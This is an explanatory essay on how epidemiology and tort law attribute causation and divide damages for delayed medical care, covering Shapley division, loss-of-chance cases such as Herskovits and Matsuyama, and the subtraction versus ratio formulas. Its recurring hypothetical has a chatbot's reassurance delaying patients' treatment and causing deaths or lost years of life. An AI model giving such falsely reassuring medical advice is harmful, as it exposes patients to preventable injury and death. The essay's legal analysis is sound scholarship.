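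The radiation might have caused harmful mutations in six soldiers and had no effect on the others, and so contributed to 25% of the leukaemias. But it might instead have made every leukaemia appear five years sooner, and so contributed to all 24. Without the radiation, 18 of the soldiers would still have fallen ill within the 20 years, only later, and the six who fell ill in the last five years would have done so after the study ended.

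Greenland and Robins call the share of cases in which the exposure played a part the etiologic fraction. Here it could be 25% or 100%, and a larger study would not settle which, because both explanations predict the same number of cases. Choosing between them requires knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia. Greenland and Robins therefore object to using the excess fraction as the probability of causation in compensation claims, where it tends to be too low.

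Their objection depends on what counts as the harm. The radiation was responsible for six cases on either explanation if the harm is developing leukaemia within 20 years, but it could be responsible for all 24 if the harm is developing leukaemia when the soldier did. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count an exposure as a cause if, without it, the event would have happened later or not at all. For a death, only "later" is possible, since everyone dies eventually.

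Hazard ratios have the same problem. Greenland and Robins consider an exposure that halves everyone's remaining life. Suppose unexposed people live another ten years on average, exposed people live another five, and death rates are constant in both groups. The exposure hastened every death, so the etiologic fraction is 100%. The hazard ratio is 2, which seems to imply that half of the deaths were due to the exposure. After ten years, 86% of exposed people have died, compared with 63% of unexposed people, so the excess fraction is only 27%.

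Counting years of life lost is more informative when delay shortens the life of someone who was already dying. Suppose 100 people with incurable cancer would have lived an average of 14 months with prompt treatment, but a chatbot's reassurance delays their treatment and they live an average of 11 months. All 100 die within five years either way, so the excess fraction for five-year deaths is zero. Tian and Pearl's bounds are also zero, because nobody would have survived for five years without the advice. Yet the patients have lost a total of 300 months of life, or 25 years.

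One patient who dies of a curable cancer at 55, and would otherwise have lived to 80, also loses 25 years. A study that counts deaths within five years would record one extra death for this patient but miss the loss to the other 100 patients. Adding up years treats the two losses as equal, which people may reasonably dispute.

Researchers can estimate the average number of years lost if they have a good comparison group. But the loss may vary widely between patients, and Greenland and Robins warn that estimating the loss for people who died at a particular time again requires strong biological assumptions.

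They also don't think years lost is always the best measure. A dormitory may save homeless people from freezing to death even if some of them soon die of the effects of alcoholism. Their deaths from cold would still have mattered, however few years they had left. The same is true of an old man with a few months to live who dies at home of a treatable infection because a chatbot told him to rest.

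### Two delays and one death

Suppose a patient's AI consultation delays care by four weeks, the queue at a clinic delays it by another four, and only a wait of six weeks or more is fatal. The patient waits eight weeks and dies. If either delay had been removed, the wait would have been four weeks and the patient would have lived. Each is therefore a but-for cause, meaning that the death would not have happened without it, so the probability of causation is 100% for the advice and 100% for the queue.

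The figures can correctly total 200% because each one estimates what would have happened if one particular thing had been different. Epidemiologists often see totals above 100%. For example, some people develop lung cancer only because they both smoked and worked with asbestos. Removing either exposure would have prevented the disease, so these cases count towards the totals for both smoking and asbestos.

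*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a sufficient cause as a set of component causes that together produce an outcome. The strength of one component depends on how common the others are. Suppose an illness is fatal only if a four-week delay caused by a chatbot is followed by a four-week clinic queue. If every clinic in a region has such a queue, the delay kills every patient with the illness. If only one clinic in ten has one and the rest see patients immediately, a delay caused by identical advice kills one in ten.

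The 200% becomes a problem when someone has to pay. If the AI company and the clinic each paid for the whole loss, the patient's family would receive double compensation. Greenland and Robins separate the deaths due to both factors from those due to only one. Take 100 patients who died after both a chatbot delay and a queue:

- 10 would have lived without the advice but not without the queue alone
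- 20 would have lived without the queue but not without the advice alone
- 40 would have lived if either had been absent
- 30 would have died anyway

Of the 100 deaths, 50 would not have happened without the advice and 60 would not have happened without the queue. These add up to 110 because the 40 deaths that required both delays are counted twice. If half of those 40 are attributed to each cause, the advice accounts for 10 + 20 = 30 deaths and the queue for 20 + 20 = 40. The total is then 70, the number of deaths that would not have happened if neither delay had occurred.

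Research can, in principle, estimate the 10, 20 and 40, but it can't show that the 40 should be split in half. Greenland and Robins call that division "a legal rather than a scientific problem". At the time they wrote, American smokers with lung cancer who had been exposed to asbestos at work usually received full compensation from the company responsible for the asbestos. The courts were in effect attributing all of the joint cases to the company.

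### Shapley division

The best-known rule for dividing joint effects comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. Applied to a harm, the rule sets each contributor's share to the amount of harm it adds when the contributors are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

With two delays, there are only two orders:

- advice first, then the queue: the advice adds no death and the queue adds one
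- queue first, then the advice: the queue adds no death and the advice adds one

Each adds half a death on average, so each gets 50%.

Epidemiologists apply the same idea to whole populations. In *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009) removed risk factors for cardiovascular disease in every possible order and averaged the results. In the example of 100 deaths, removing the advice first prevents 50, while removing it after the queue prevents only 10. The average is 30, the same as splitting the joint deaths equally.

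The Shapley rule can also divide a harm that grows in stages. Suppose a chatbot's reassurance leads to a burst appendix, which costs the patient $20,000, and a surgeon's error in treating it adds $40,000. The advice is a cause of both losses, because the surgeon would not have been operating on a burst appendix without the delay. Under the rule, the AI company would pay the first $20,000 and half of the remaining $40,000, for a total of $40,000, and the surgeon would pay $20,000. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that this approach fits the way American legal guidance divides damages, first by causation and then by responsibility.

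The case for the rule is Young's proof that it is the only one that divides the whole harm, gives two contributors equal shares if they add the same harm to every combination of the others, and never reduces a contributor's share when the harm it adds stays the same or grows. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) adopts similar conditions for dividing blame within a group.

### Objections to the division

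The 50–50 split between the two delays comes entirely from the condition of equal treatment. Ferey and Dehez consider a division "unobjectionable" if nobody pays less than the harm they would have caused alone or more than the harm they added. Neither delay alone would have killed the patient, but adding either one to the other caused the death, so any split from 0–100 to 100–0 meets this standard. Ferey and Dehez allow a judge to give the parties different weights, for example because one was more negligent, but the weights have to come from the judge's view of the parties' conduct.

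The shares also depend on how someone describes the contributors. A wait of six weeks or more is fatal in every row of this table.

| Contributors to the wait | But-for causes | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| Advice 4 weeks, queue 4 | Both | 1/2 each |
| Advice 5 weeks, queue 2 | Both | 1/2 each |
| Advice 4 weeks, GP queue 2, scan queue 2 | Advice only | Advice 2/3, each queue 1/6 |
| Advice 4 weeks, queue 4, patient's hesitation 4 | None | 1/3 each |

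In the second row, the advice caused more than twice as much delay as the queue but gets the same share, because removing either delay would have saved the patient. Dividing the shares in proportion to weeks of delay would give the advice 5/7, or 71%. The third row is the original case with the clinic's four weeks counted as two separate queues. The advice and the eight-week wait are unchanged, but the advice's share rises from a half to two thirds. A company and a clinic would therefore have good reason to disagree about how many queues to count.

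In the bottom row, the patient waits 12 weeks, and removing any one delay still leaves a fatal wait of eight. None of the three delays is a but-for cause, so a court that applied the but-for test alone would hold nobody responsible. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss a similar example from American legal guidance, in which three people lean on a parked car and push it off a mountain, though any two of them would have been enough. Some legal scholars instead count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of factors that was enough to produce the harm. The advice, the queue and the patient's hesitation all qualify, because any two of them are enough and one alone is not. The Shapley rule has the advantage of dividing the harm among the causes, while this test only identifies them.

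Some philosophers deny that there is anything to measure. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, published on Justice Everywhere, Sartorio argues that it makes no sense to ask whether a large but unnecessary contribution is more of a cause than a small but necessary one, because causes bring about an outcome by acting together. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) also reject measurable degrees of causal contribution in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*. On this view, both delays caused the patient's death, and "50%" describes a way of dividing responsibility for it.

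Other measures of responsibility are not designed to add up to 100%. *Responsibility and blame* proposes a scale based on how close a factor came to being decisive. A but-for cause scores 1, and a factor that would have been a but-for cause if one other factor had been absent scores 1/2. The two original delays score 1 each, for a total of 2, and the three delays in the bottom row score 1/2 each, for a total of 1.5. This scale does not give courts a way to divide a payment, but it seems closer to how people ordinarily assign responsibility, since a chatbot's bad advice does not make a clinic less responsible for a dangerous queue.

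Dividing responsibility between the AI company and the clinic also doesn't have to limit what the family can recover from each. Under joint and several liability, a standard principle in American tort law, the family could recover the full amount from either one. Whichever one paid could then claim a contribution from the other, and no one would need to choose between 50–50 and some other split until then.

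## Loss of chance in medical law: what counts as the injury

Before a court can divide damages between a company and a clinic, the patient's family has to prove that negligence caused the death. In England, Australia and the United States, they must ordinarily show that the patient would more likely than not have survived with proper care. They recover full damages if the patient's chance of survival with proper care was 51%, but nothing if it was 49%.

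A late cancer diagnosis often fails this test because cancer kills many patients even when doctors find it promptly. The table applies the rule to five invented patients who died after a late diagnosis. The third column uses the excess fraction as the probability, on the assumption that the delay helped nobody and that nothing else is known about the patient.

| Chance of survival with prompt diagnosis | Chance after the delay | Probability that the delay caused the death | Damages |
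|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% | Full |
| 80% | 65% | 15 ÷ 35 = 43% | None |
| 51% | 0% | 51% | Full |
| 49% | 0% | 49% | None |
| 39% | 25% | 14 ÷ 75 = 19% | None |

The patient in the second row would probably have survived with a prompt diagnosis, but the family still loses because 20 of every 35 such patients who die would have died anyway. Pressman (2026), in *Probabilistic Tort Law*, points out that some courts and commentators discuss the problem as if it affected only patients with less than an even chance of survival.

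Courts can also make the opposite mistake and treat an ordinary injury claim as a claim for a lost chance. In a 2017 Nebraska case, experts testified that a doctor's negligence had raised the risk of a patient's cancer returning from 30% to 75%. Simons (2023), in *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, argues that the claim would have met the ordinary test if the cancer had returned, since negligence accounted for 45 of the 75 percentage points. The court treated it as a claim for a lost chance and rejected it, though it noted that the cancer had not come back.

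Under the loss-of-chance doctrine, families who fail the ordinary test can recover part of the damages. Courts disagree about whether to accept the doctrine, and those that accept it disagree about what injury they are compensating.

### Herskovits, King and Matsuyama

The best-known American case is the Washington Supreme Court's *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound* (1983). Leslie Herskovits had been a Group Health patient for more than 20 years when he saw a doctor there in December 1974 about a persistent cough. The doctor prescribed cough medicine. Six months later, after he had consulted a physician elsewhere, a test revealed lung cancer. Surgeons removed the lung, but Herskovits died in March 1977, aged 60.

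Doctors found his tumour at stage 2 in June 1975. His widow's expert put the chance of surviving for five years at 39% with a stage 1 tumour and 25% with a stage 2 tumour. Nobody could tell how far the tumour had developed by December 1974. By this measure, the delay reduced his chance of survival by at most 14 percentage points, and not at all if the tumour had already reached stage 2 by then. One of Group Health's doctors testified that an earlier diagnosis would not have lengthened his life.

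The trial court dismissed the case because Herskovits would probably have died anyway. The Supreme Court reinstated it, but the judges in the majority gave different reasons.

Justice Dore treated the death as the injury. He held that once a family shows that negligence raised the risk of death, a jury may decide whether the negligence caused the death. He wrote that a stricter rule would give doctors "a blanket release from liability" whenever a patient had less than an even chance of survival, however careless the doctors had been.

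Justice Pearson rejected this reasoning and defined the injury as the husband's reduced chance of survival rather than his death. The widow would have had to lose if the injury was the death, but she had already met the ordinary standard of proof for the reduced chance, because her expert had testified that the delay probably reduced it substantially. Later courts have mostly followed Pearson's opinion.

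Pearson took the idea from the legal scholar Joseph King, who argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1981 that courts were confusing what caused a loss with what the loss consisted of. King imagined a doctor who fails to diagnose a cancer until it is inoperable, though a timely diagnosis would have given the patient a 30% chance of recovery. The ordinary rule treats a 30% chance as nothing and a 60% chance as a certainty. King thought the patient should be compensated for the 30% chance itself, which the doctor had undoubtedly destroyed.

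Courts put a value on uncertain prospects in other cases. In an example from Simons, a careless driver kills a pedestrian who already had a 30% risk of dying from cancer, and the court reduces the damages to reflect that risk. But the driver certainly caused the death, and the only uncertainty is how much the pedestrian lost. With a late diagnosis, the doctor may not have caused the death at all. King's argument therefore works only if a chance of survival is itself something a patient can lose.

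The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court adopted that view in 2008 in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama was 42 when he first saw Dr Neil Birnbaum in 1995, complaining of heartburn. Birnbaum knew that Matsuyama had an increased risk of stomach cancer because he had smoked and had lived in Japan and Korea for his first 24 years. Birnbaum ordered no tests and recommended over-the-counter medicines. In May 1999, after Matsuyama reported vomiting and sudden weight loss, scans revealed a tumour. He died that October.

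The jury found that Matsuyama had stage 2 cancer and a 37.5% chance of survival when Birnbaum was first negligent. That figure fell within the ranges that experts for the two sides had given for that stage, 30% to 50% and 25% to 40%. The jury valued the full loss at $875,000 and awarded 37.5% of it, or $328,125.

A chance of 37.5% means that prompt treatment would have saved three of every eight such patients. Sebok (2008) points out in *Massachusetts’ Supreme Judicial Court Embraces the “Loss of a Chance” Doctrine* that nobody can tell which three. If eight doctors each misdiagnosed one of these patients, three would have caused a death, but under the ordinary rule none would pay anything.

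The court unanimously upheld the award without relaxing the standard of proof. A family must still show that negligence more likely than not caused an injury, but the injury can be a lower chance of survival. The judges called the doctrine "a theory of injury" and said it does not change how families prove causation.

### Hotson, Gregg and Tabet

English courts have long compensated people for lost chances outside medicine. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman recovered damages because the organiser of a beauty contest had not told her in time that she had reached the final selection. But the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, twice refused to compensate patients for lost chances.

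In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a 13-year-old boy injured his hip when he fell from a tree. The hospital missed the injury and sent him home for five days. The blood supply to the top of his thigh bone failed, leaving him permanently disabled. The trial judge found a 75% probability that this would have happened even with prompt treatment, and awarded him 25% of full damages for the lost chance.

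The Lords overturned the award. They reasoned that whether enough blood vessels were intact to save the hip when the boy reached hospital was a question of past fact, which courts decide on the balance of probabilities. Since the fall had probably already destroyed too many vessels, the Lords treated the hip as beyond saving by then, so the hospital had not deprived him of a chance to save it. They left open the possibility of claims for a lost chance in other medical cases.

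The contest in *Chaplin* was different because the judges had not yet chosen the winners when the woman missed her appointment. The 25% in *Hotson* may reflect only the doctors' uncertainty. If so, 25 of 100 boys with the same fall had a hip that could be saved and 75 did not, and no individual boy had a 25% chance to lose. The same doubt applies to Herskovits, whose tumour had reached one stage or the other by December 1974.

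*Gregg v Scott* (2005) concerned a GP who told Malcolm Gregg in November 1994 that a lump under his arm was harmless fatty tissue. It was a lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and treatment began about nine months late. The trial judge found that the delay had reduced his chance of surviving ten years free of the disease from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two.

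Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought it irrational to compensate a patient who loses a 55% prospect of recovery but not one who loses a 45% prospect. Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, considered compensating for lost chances too far-reaching a change for judges to make, given its cost to insurers and the National Health Service. Baroness Hale pointed out that defendants could use the argument too. If the lost chance is the injury, a patient who proves a 60% probability that negligence caused the harm should receive only 60% of the damages now awarded in full.

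Australia's High Court reached the same result in *Tabet v Gett* (2010). A six-year-old girl, Reema Tabet, was in hospital with headaches and vomiting in January 1991, and her doctor should have ordered a brain scan a day earlier than he did. She had a brain tumour and suffered permanent brain damage. The trial judge found that the delay had deprived her of a 40% chance of a better outcome. The state's appeal court thought the evidence supported no more than 15% and rejected the claim in any case. The High Court unanimously dismissed her appeal, and most of the judges held that negligence law does not compensate patients for losing a chance like hers.

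### The count of American states

A 2015 survey by Guest, Schap and Tran, which Pressman cites, found that 24 states had adopted some version of the doctrine and 17 had rejected it. Another four had put off a decision, and five had not considered the question.

The numbers have changed slightly since then. Oregon's supreme court accepted a patient's claim for a lost chance in 2017. In 2020, Hawaii's supreme court declined to treat a lost chance as a separate injury, because juries there could already consider one when deciding whether negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. North Carolina's supreme court also refused to treat a stroke patient's lost chance as a separate injury that year, in *Parkes v. Hermann*, and left any change to the legislature. Maryland's highest court reaffirmed its rejection of loss-of-chance claims in 2022.

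The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, professors and lawyers, publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements. Its members approved a volume on medical malpractice on 17 May 2024, according to the institute's announcement in *Torts* (2024). Section 8 of the volume covers lost chance. According to Pressman, the 2024 draft of that section takes the same position as Pearson and King, keeping the ordinary standard of proof and recognising the lost chance as the injury.

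A Restatement does not bind courts, so states that have rejected the doctrine can continue to do so. The drafters found that only about half of the states with a lost-chance rule define the injury as the lost chance itself. But most of the others adopted their rules early, without explicitly considering this definition, and almost all the high courts that compared the two approaches chose the lost chance.

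### Two arguments for partial damages

The argument that the lost chance is the injury has three premises:

1. A chance of survival is valuable in itself, even if it is below 50%. Patients would pay for it.
2. The doctor's negligence more likely than not reduced that chance.
3. Someone who negligently takes a thing of value from a person they had a duty to protect owes them compensation for it.

It follows that the doctor owes the patient the value of the lost chance, and the ordinary standard of proof stays intact.

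The alternative, which Simons defends, treats the death as the injury and relaxes the standard of proof:

1. The injury is the death, and there is a real but less than even probability that negligence caused it.
2. Nobody can find out whether this patient would have lived, and that is not the patient's fault.
3. Under the ordinary rule, doctors who treat patients with poor prospects would escape liability again and again.
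4. Courts already make exceptions to the ordinary rule when it would produce injustice of this kind.

On this view, the doctor should pay a share of the damages that reflects the probability of having caused the death.

Simons's best-known example of such an exception is *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man. One hit him, but nobody could tell which. The court held each hunter liable unless he could prove he hadn't caused the injury. It could have held that each had taken away the man's chance of avoiding injury, but Simons considers that an obvious fiction. The comparison with late diagnosis is imperfect, because one of the hunters certainly caused the injury, whereas a late diagnosis may have harmed nobody.

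Pressman describes the choice as between a "caused loss of chance" and a "chance of caused loss". The choice affects both the reason for an award and its size, because each view suggests a different formula for partial damages.

### A patient who recovers

Suppose a late diagnosis reduces a woman's chance of survival from 39% to 25%, but treatment cures her. If the lost chance is the injury, she was injured as soon as her chance fell, and her recovery does not undo it. She should receive as much for those 14 percentage points as the family of a patient who died. If death is the injury, she is owed nothing for the lost chance. Under either view, she could claim for any extra surgery or pain the delay caused.

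Paying her for the lost chance of surviving the cancer seems wrong, because she survived. A defender of the lost-chance view might reply that a thief who steals one of a man's lottery tickets owes him its price even if he wins with another. But the cases differ, because the man could have sold the stolen ticket or won a second prize with it, while the woman could not have sold her chance or survived the same cancer twice.

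Most courts that have considered the question refuse to award damages until the patient has suffered physical harm. New Mexico's supreme court has held both that the lost chance is the injury and that the patient must show actual harm. Simons finds it inconsistent to measure the loss by the odds on the day of the mistake and then wait to see whether the patient falls ill. Pressman considers the requirement of actual harm ad hoc. The few courts that do award damages for a risk of future harm, including those of Indiana and Minnesota, are more consistent in treating the lost chance as the injury.

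Defining the injury as a lost chance also makes it unclear when a patient should sue, a question the 2024 Restatement leaves open. If the injury is complete when her odds fall, the legal deadline for suing could pass before she knows whether she will survive. Gregg, for example, was still alive when the Lords ruled, more than ten years after his GP's mistake.

The relaxed-proof view handles the woman's case better and matches what most courts do in practice. But it requires judges to admit they are making an exception to a basic rule, which many are reluctant to do. Simons thinks redefining the injury became popular largely because it seemed to avoid that admission.

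### Group statistics and one patient

Another objection is that survival rates describe groups and cannot show what happened to one person. Maryland's highest court raised this objection in *Fennell v. Southern Maryland Hospital* (1990), arguing that partial damages are wrong in every case. In the earlier example, 45 of 100 patients die after a negligent delay, and 30 would have died without it. Fifteen families deserve full damages and 30 deserve none. A rule that gives each family part of the damages is wrong 45 times, while the ordinary rule, which gives them all nothing, is wrong only 15 times.

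Simons accepts the arithmetic but replies that the number of errors is the wrong test. All 15 of the ordinary rule's errors favour the doctor, who causes 15 deaths and pays for none of them. If evidence could identify those 15 patients, courts should award full damages to their families alone. Partial damages are a second-best remedy for when no such evidence exists.

In *Matsuyama*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected the defendants' argument that survival statistics are speculative. It reasoned that the size of a probability is different from how reliably anyone can estimate it. An estimate of 49% is no more speculative than an equally well-supported estimate of 51%, for which courts already award full damages.

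This answers the complaint that the statistics are guesswork, but not the objection in *Hotson*. The court described a patient's probability of survival as part of the patient's condition. But if the tumour was already incurable, even a reliable figure of 37.5% would describe the group and not anything this patient had. The relaxed-proof view does not require patients to possess a chance, because it uses the percentage only to express how likely it is that prompt treatment would have saved this patient.

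### Liability for risk and where to stop

If losing a chance is an injury, it is hard to explain why only patients can sue for it. A speeding driver reduces the chance that everyone on the road will get home safely. Simons argues that the lost-chance view, applied consistently, would allow all of them to claim damages, even if the driver hit nobody. Requiring physical harm would block most of those claims, but would still allow claims from anyone whose injury the driver possibly, though not probably, caused.

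The Massachusetts judges limited their ruling to medical negligence and gave four reasons:

- Reliable statistics are more often available in medicine.
- Patients expect their doctor to take every reasonable step to improve their chances.
- Many patients already have less than an even chance when they seek treatment.
- Without the doctrine, patients would bear the cost of mistakes that doctors are better placed to prevent.

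Simons doubts that the second reason separates doctors from other people with a duty to protect someone. For example, a landlord may have a duty to protect tenants from violent attacks, but Simons would not award partial damages to a tenant whom better locks might have saved.

He relies instead on the quality of the evidence and on what he calls a recurring pocket of immunity. If a teenager runs through a shop and slips on an overpolished floor, no study shows how much the polish raised the risk. The ordinary rule also doesn't protect careless shopkeepers in general, because the polish will clearly be to blame for other accidents. But under the same rule, a doctor who treats only patients with a 30% chance of survival could be negligent for years and almost never have to pay for a death.

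The argument from immunity is strongest for specialists whose patients are already very ill, and weaker for a GP who misses an early symptom. Some patients with a persistent cough have cancers that prompt treatment would probably cure, so a careless GP still risks having to pay full damages. Simons acknowledges that a doctor may not know at the time whether a patient's family could prove causation. He also notes that doctors have professional and personal reasons to be careful, besides the threat of a lawsuit.

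The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld tries to justify the doctrine without redefining the injury or openly relaxing the standard of proof. As Pressman explains, Geistfeld starts from the doctor's duty to treat all patients competently, however ill they are. If doctors could escape liability whenever a patient would probably have died anyway, they would in effect owe no duty to the sickest patients. Geistfeld would therefore bar doctors from using the existing illness to deny liability, and let the court consider it only when setting damages.

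Pressman objects that this still relaxes the standard of proof, because it removes the evidence that prevents the family from meeting the ordinary standard. He also finds Geistfeld's category arbitrary. Patients with poor prospects can never recover damages under the ordinary rule, but patients as a whole sometimes can, and it is unclear why the law should consider the narrower group. Simons thinks Geistfeld's idea is promising but says it cannot explain cases in which doctors harmed patients who had no existing illness.

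Sebok asked why, if the injury is the lost chance, families who prove an 80% probability that negligence caused the death should receive 100% of their damages. Massachusetts still allows this. Under *Loss of Chance*, the state's model jury instruction, jurors consider a lost chance only if they have decided that the negligence did not cause the death. A family's damages therefore fall from the full amount to about half when the probability drops from just above 50% to just below it.

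Pressman would remove that jump by abandoning the limits. He proposes partial damages in every negligence case where causation is uncertain, inside and outside medicine, including those where the claimant can meet the ordinary test. Baroness Hale had seen the same implication in *Gregg* and treated it as a reason to reject the doctrine. In the first row of the opening table, Pressman's rule would reduce the family's award from 100% of their loss to 80%.

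## Subtraction or ratio: computing the value of a lost chance

A court that awards a family part of its damages has to decide how large the part should be. Write F for full damages, the sum the family would receive if the error had certainly caused the death. Write R0 for the risk of death with proper care and R1 for the risk after the error. Courts and scholars disagree over two formulas:

- subtraction method: (R1 − R0) × F
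- ratio method: (R1 − R0) ÷ R1 × F

F reflects the patient's age, earnings and health. It leaves out any extra surgery or pain that the error certainly caused, because the doctor pays for those in full under either formula.

| Risk with proper care | Risk after the error | Subtraction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 75% | 14% of F | 14 ÷ 75 = 18.7% of F |
| 30% | 45% | 15% of F | 15 ÷ 45 = 33.3% of F |
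| 60% | 100% | 40% of F | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% of F |

The first row is the Herskovits case, with his 39% and 25% chances of survival converted to risks of death. The third comes from King's 1981 article, in which a doctor misdiagnoses a heart attack that the patient had a 40% chance of surviving. If F is $1 million, the family in the middle row receives $150,000 under one formula and $333,333 under the other.

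The ratio award is the subtraction award divided by R1. When the error makes death certain, R1 is 100%, so the two formulas agree, as in the last row. In every other case the ratio award is larger, and the gap grows as R1 falls. Simons lists cases in which the error raises the risk by half. If the risk goes from 60% to 90%, subtraction gives 30% of F and the ratio gives 33%. If it goes from 2% to 3%, subtraction gives 1% and the ratio still gives 33%.

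### One hundred patients

Simons argues for the ratio based on what a court knows at trial. After the doctor's mistake, the patient in the middle row still had a 55% chance of surviving. By the trial the patient has died, so that chance no longer counts. The death was either one of the 30 in every 100 that would have happened anyway or one of the 15 that the error added. The probability that it was one of the 15 is 15 ÷ 45. This is the excess fraction, which is the lowest value the probability of causation can take if there is no confounding.

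The totals for 100 such patients support the argument. The error causes 15 deaths, a loss of 15F.

| Who is paid, and how | Each payment | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 45 bereaved families, by ratio | 33.3% of F | 15F |
| 45 bereaved families, by subtraction | 15% of F | 6.75F |
| All 100 patients or their families, by subtraction | 15% of F | 15F |

The last row shows that the arithmetic of subtraction is sound. Fifteen per cent of F is fair compensation for raising one patient's risk by 15 percentage points, as long as the doctor pays it to everyone who ran the risk, including the 55 who survived. Subtraction compensates patients for exposure to risk, whereas the ratio method compensates families for deaths, weighting each death by the probability that the error caused it.

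Most American courts with a lost-chance rule use subtraction but award damages only when the patient has died or been physically harmed. The doctor therefore pays a fraction of the loss equal to R1, which is 75% on the figures in *Herskovits*, 45% in the middle row, and only 3% when the risk rose from 2% to 3%.

Pressman describes a third formula, which few courts use. It subtracts R0 from 100% instead of from R1, because the patient did die. With the *Herskovits* figures, each family would receive 39% of F. Of 100 such patients, 75 would die, 14 of them because of the error, so the doctor would pay a total of about 29F for a loss of 14F.

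Subtraction suits a patient who is alive at trial and may die of the disease. In a 1995 Louisiana case, a late diagnosis had raised a woman's risk of dying of cancer from 25% to 58%, and the appeal court upheld an award that included 33% for the risk of death. Simons approves of the calculation because she still had a 42% chance of survival. If she had died before the trial, 33 of every 58 such deaths, or 57%, would have been due to the delay, and her family could have claimed full damages under the ordinary rule. He is less sure that courts should award damages for a future risk at all.

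### Why courts subtract

Nearly every court that awards partial damages uses subtraction. Under the Massachusetts model instruction, *Loss of Chance*, jurors write down the patient's chance of survival before and after the malpractice, subtract the second from the first, and multiply the result by full damages.

The main legal reason for using subtraction is the theory that the lost chance is itself the injury. On that theory, the patient is injured on the day of the mistake, so it seems natural to value the injury as of that day. Subtraction is also slightly simpler than the ratio, and in many cases the two give similar results.

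Simons suspects habit explains more than any of these reasons. King concentrated on errors that destroyed the patient's whole chance, where both methods give the same answer. Justice Pearson then relied on King in *Herskovits*, where a 25% chance remained, and later courts followed Pearson. Simons found no decision that compares the methods, and expects most courts would switch if they compared the two.

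The drafters of the Restatement on remedies compared the two methods and kept subtraction. In the explanation Pressman quotes, they did not decide who "has the better of this argument" and adopted the method that matches how courts understand the injury. They also counted the lost chances of patients who survived as part of the loss to society. They conceded that these patients seldom sue, so doctors would pay too little, but observed that many bereaved families do not sue either. Simons finds this reasoning weak because the doctor did the surviving patients no physical harm.

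He also denies that the lost-chance theory leads to subtraction. In his view, patients who survived did not lose their chance, so a court should measure the loss only among those who died. A defender of subtraction can reply that the error reduced all 100 patients' chances when it happened, and that later events cannot change what those chances were worth at the time. This reply is consistent, but anyone who makes it should be willing to compensate the survivors too.

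The legal scholar Robert Rhee, on whose work Simons builds, considers the calculation in *Matsuyama* a plain mistake. The court illustrated its formula with a patient whose chance of survival falls from 45% to 15% and whose full damages are $600,000. The formula would award 30% of that sum, or $180,000. Rhee objects that the court divided by all patients instead of only those who die. Of 100 such patients, 85 die, 30 of them because of the malpractice. By his calculation, the family should receive 30 ÷ 85 = 35.3%, or $211,765.

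The choice of formula would have made a smaller difference to the award in Matsuyama's own case. The jury awarded $328,125, treating his chance after the negligence as zero, though the evidence allowed for up to 5%. At 5%, the court's formula would have given 32.5% of $875,000, or $284,375. Rhee's would have given 32.5 ÷ 95 = 34.2%, or $299,342.

Rhee is right if the court is compensating the family for the death. If the injury is the lost chance, the court's figure is correct for each patient, and the mistake is leaving out the survivors. In a comment that Pressman quotes, the Restatement similarly treats the apparent disagreement about damages as one about the theory of liability.

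### Partial damages in strong cases

Courts generally apply either formula only to families who fail the ordinary test. A family passes that test when the error more than doubles the risk, and then receives all of F. Suppose an error raises the risk of death from 10% to 20%. The family receives 10% of F by subtraction or 50% by ratio. If the error had raised the risk to 21%, the family would receive all of F, which is 90% of F more than the subtraction award and 50% of F more than the ratio award.

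Pressman would use the ratio on both sides of the line, a reform he calls Symmetry. One of his examples is *McBride v. United States*, a 1972 federal appeals decision. Expert evidence put the death rate for coronary patients at 15% in hospital and 30% to 35% outside it, and by his account the plaintiff received full damages. Under the ratio, the award would have been between 50% (15 ÷ 30) and 57% (20 ÷ 35) of full damages.

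The example also shows that a small uncertainty about the risk can determine whether the family recovers anything. At 30% the risk has exactly doubled, so the probability of causation is 50%, and a strict court would award nothing. At 35% the family would recover everything. Under Pressman's rule, the same five-point difference would change the award by only 7% of F.

Totals make his argument from fairness easiest to follow. If 100 deaths each had a 40% probability of being due to negligence, and another 100 each had a 60% probability, then negligence caused 100 of the 200 deaths.

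| Rule | Paid for the 40% cases | Paid for the 60% cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 0 | 100F | 100F |
| Partial damages in weak cases only | 40F | 100F | 140F |
| Partial damages in both | 40F | 60F | 100F |
| Partial damages in strong cases only | 0 | 60F | 60F |

The second row covers states that have adopted loss of chance. Doctors there pay for more harm than they cause, at least if courts use the ratio. Subtraction would reduce the 40F and therefore the excess. Pressman accepts that Symmetry would be unfair in states where courts award nothing in weak cases, which are in the bottom row.

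The ordinary rule also gives the right total here, but only because the errors in the two kinds of case cancel out. Under that rule, a doctor who saw only the 40% cases would pay nothing for 40 deaths.

The best reason for partial damages in weak cases is that negligent doctors would otherwise pay nothing. This reason doesn't apply to strong cases, where they already pay. Partial damages also misdirect more money in strong cases. Suppose 100 patients die, and the probability that negligence caused each death is 80%. The ordinary rule gives full damages, F, to all 100 families, including 20 who are owed nothing, so it misdirects 20F. If each family instead receives 0.8F, the doctor pays the correct total of 80F, but no family receives the right amount. The 80 families owed full damages are short by a total of 16F and the other 20 receive 16F they are not owed, so 32F is misdirected.

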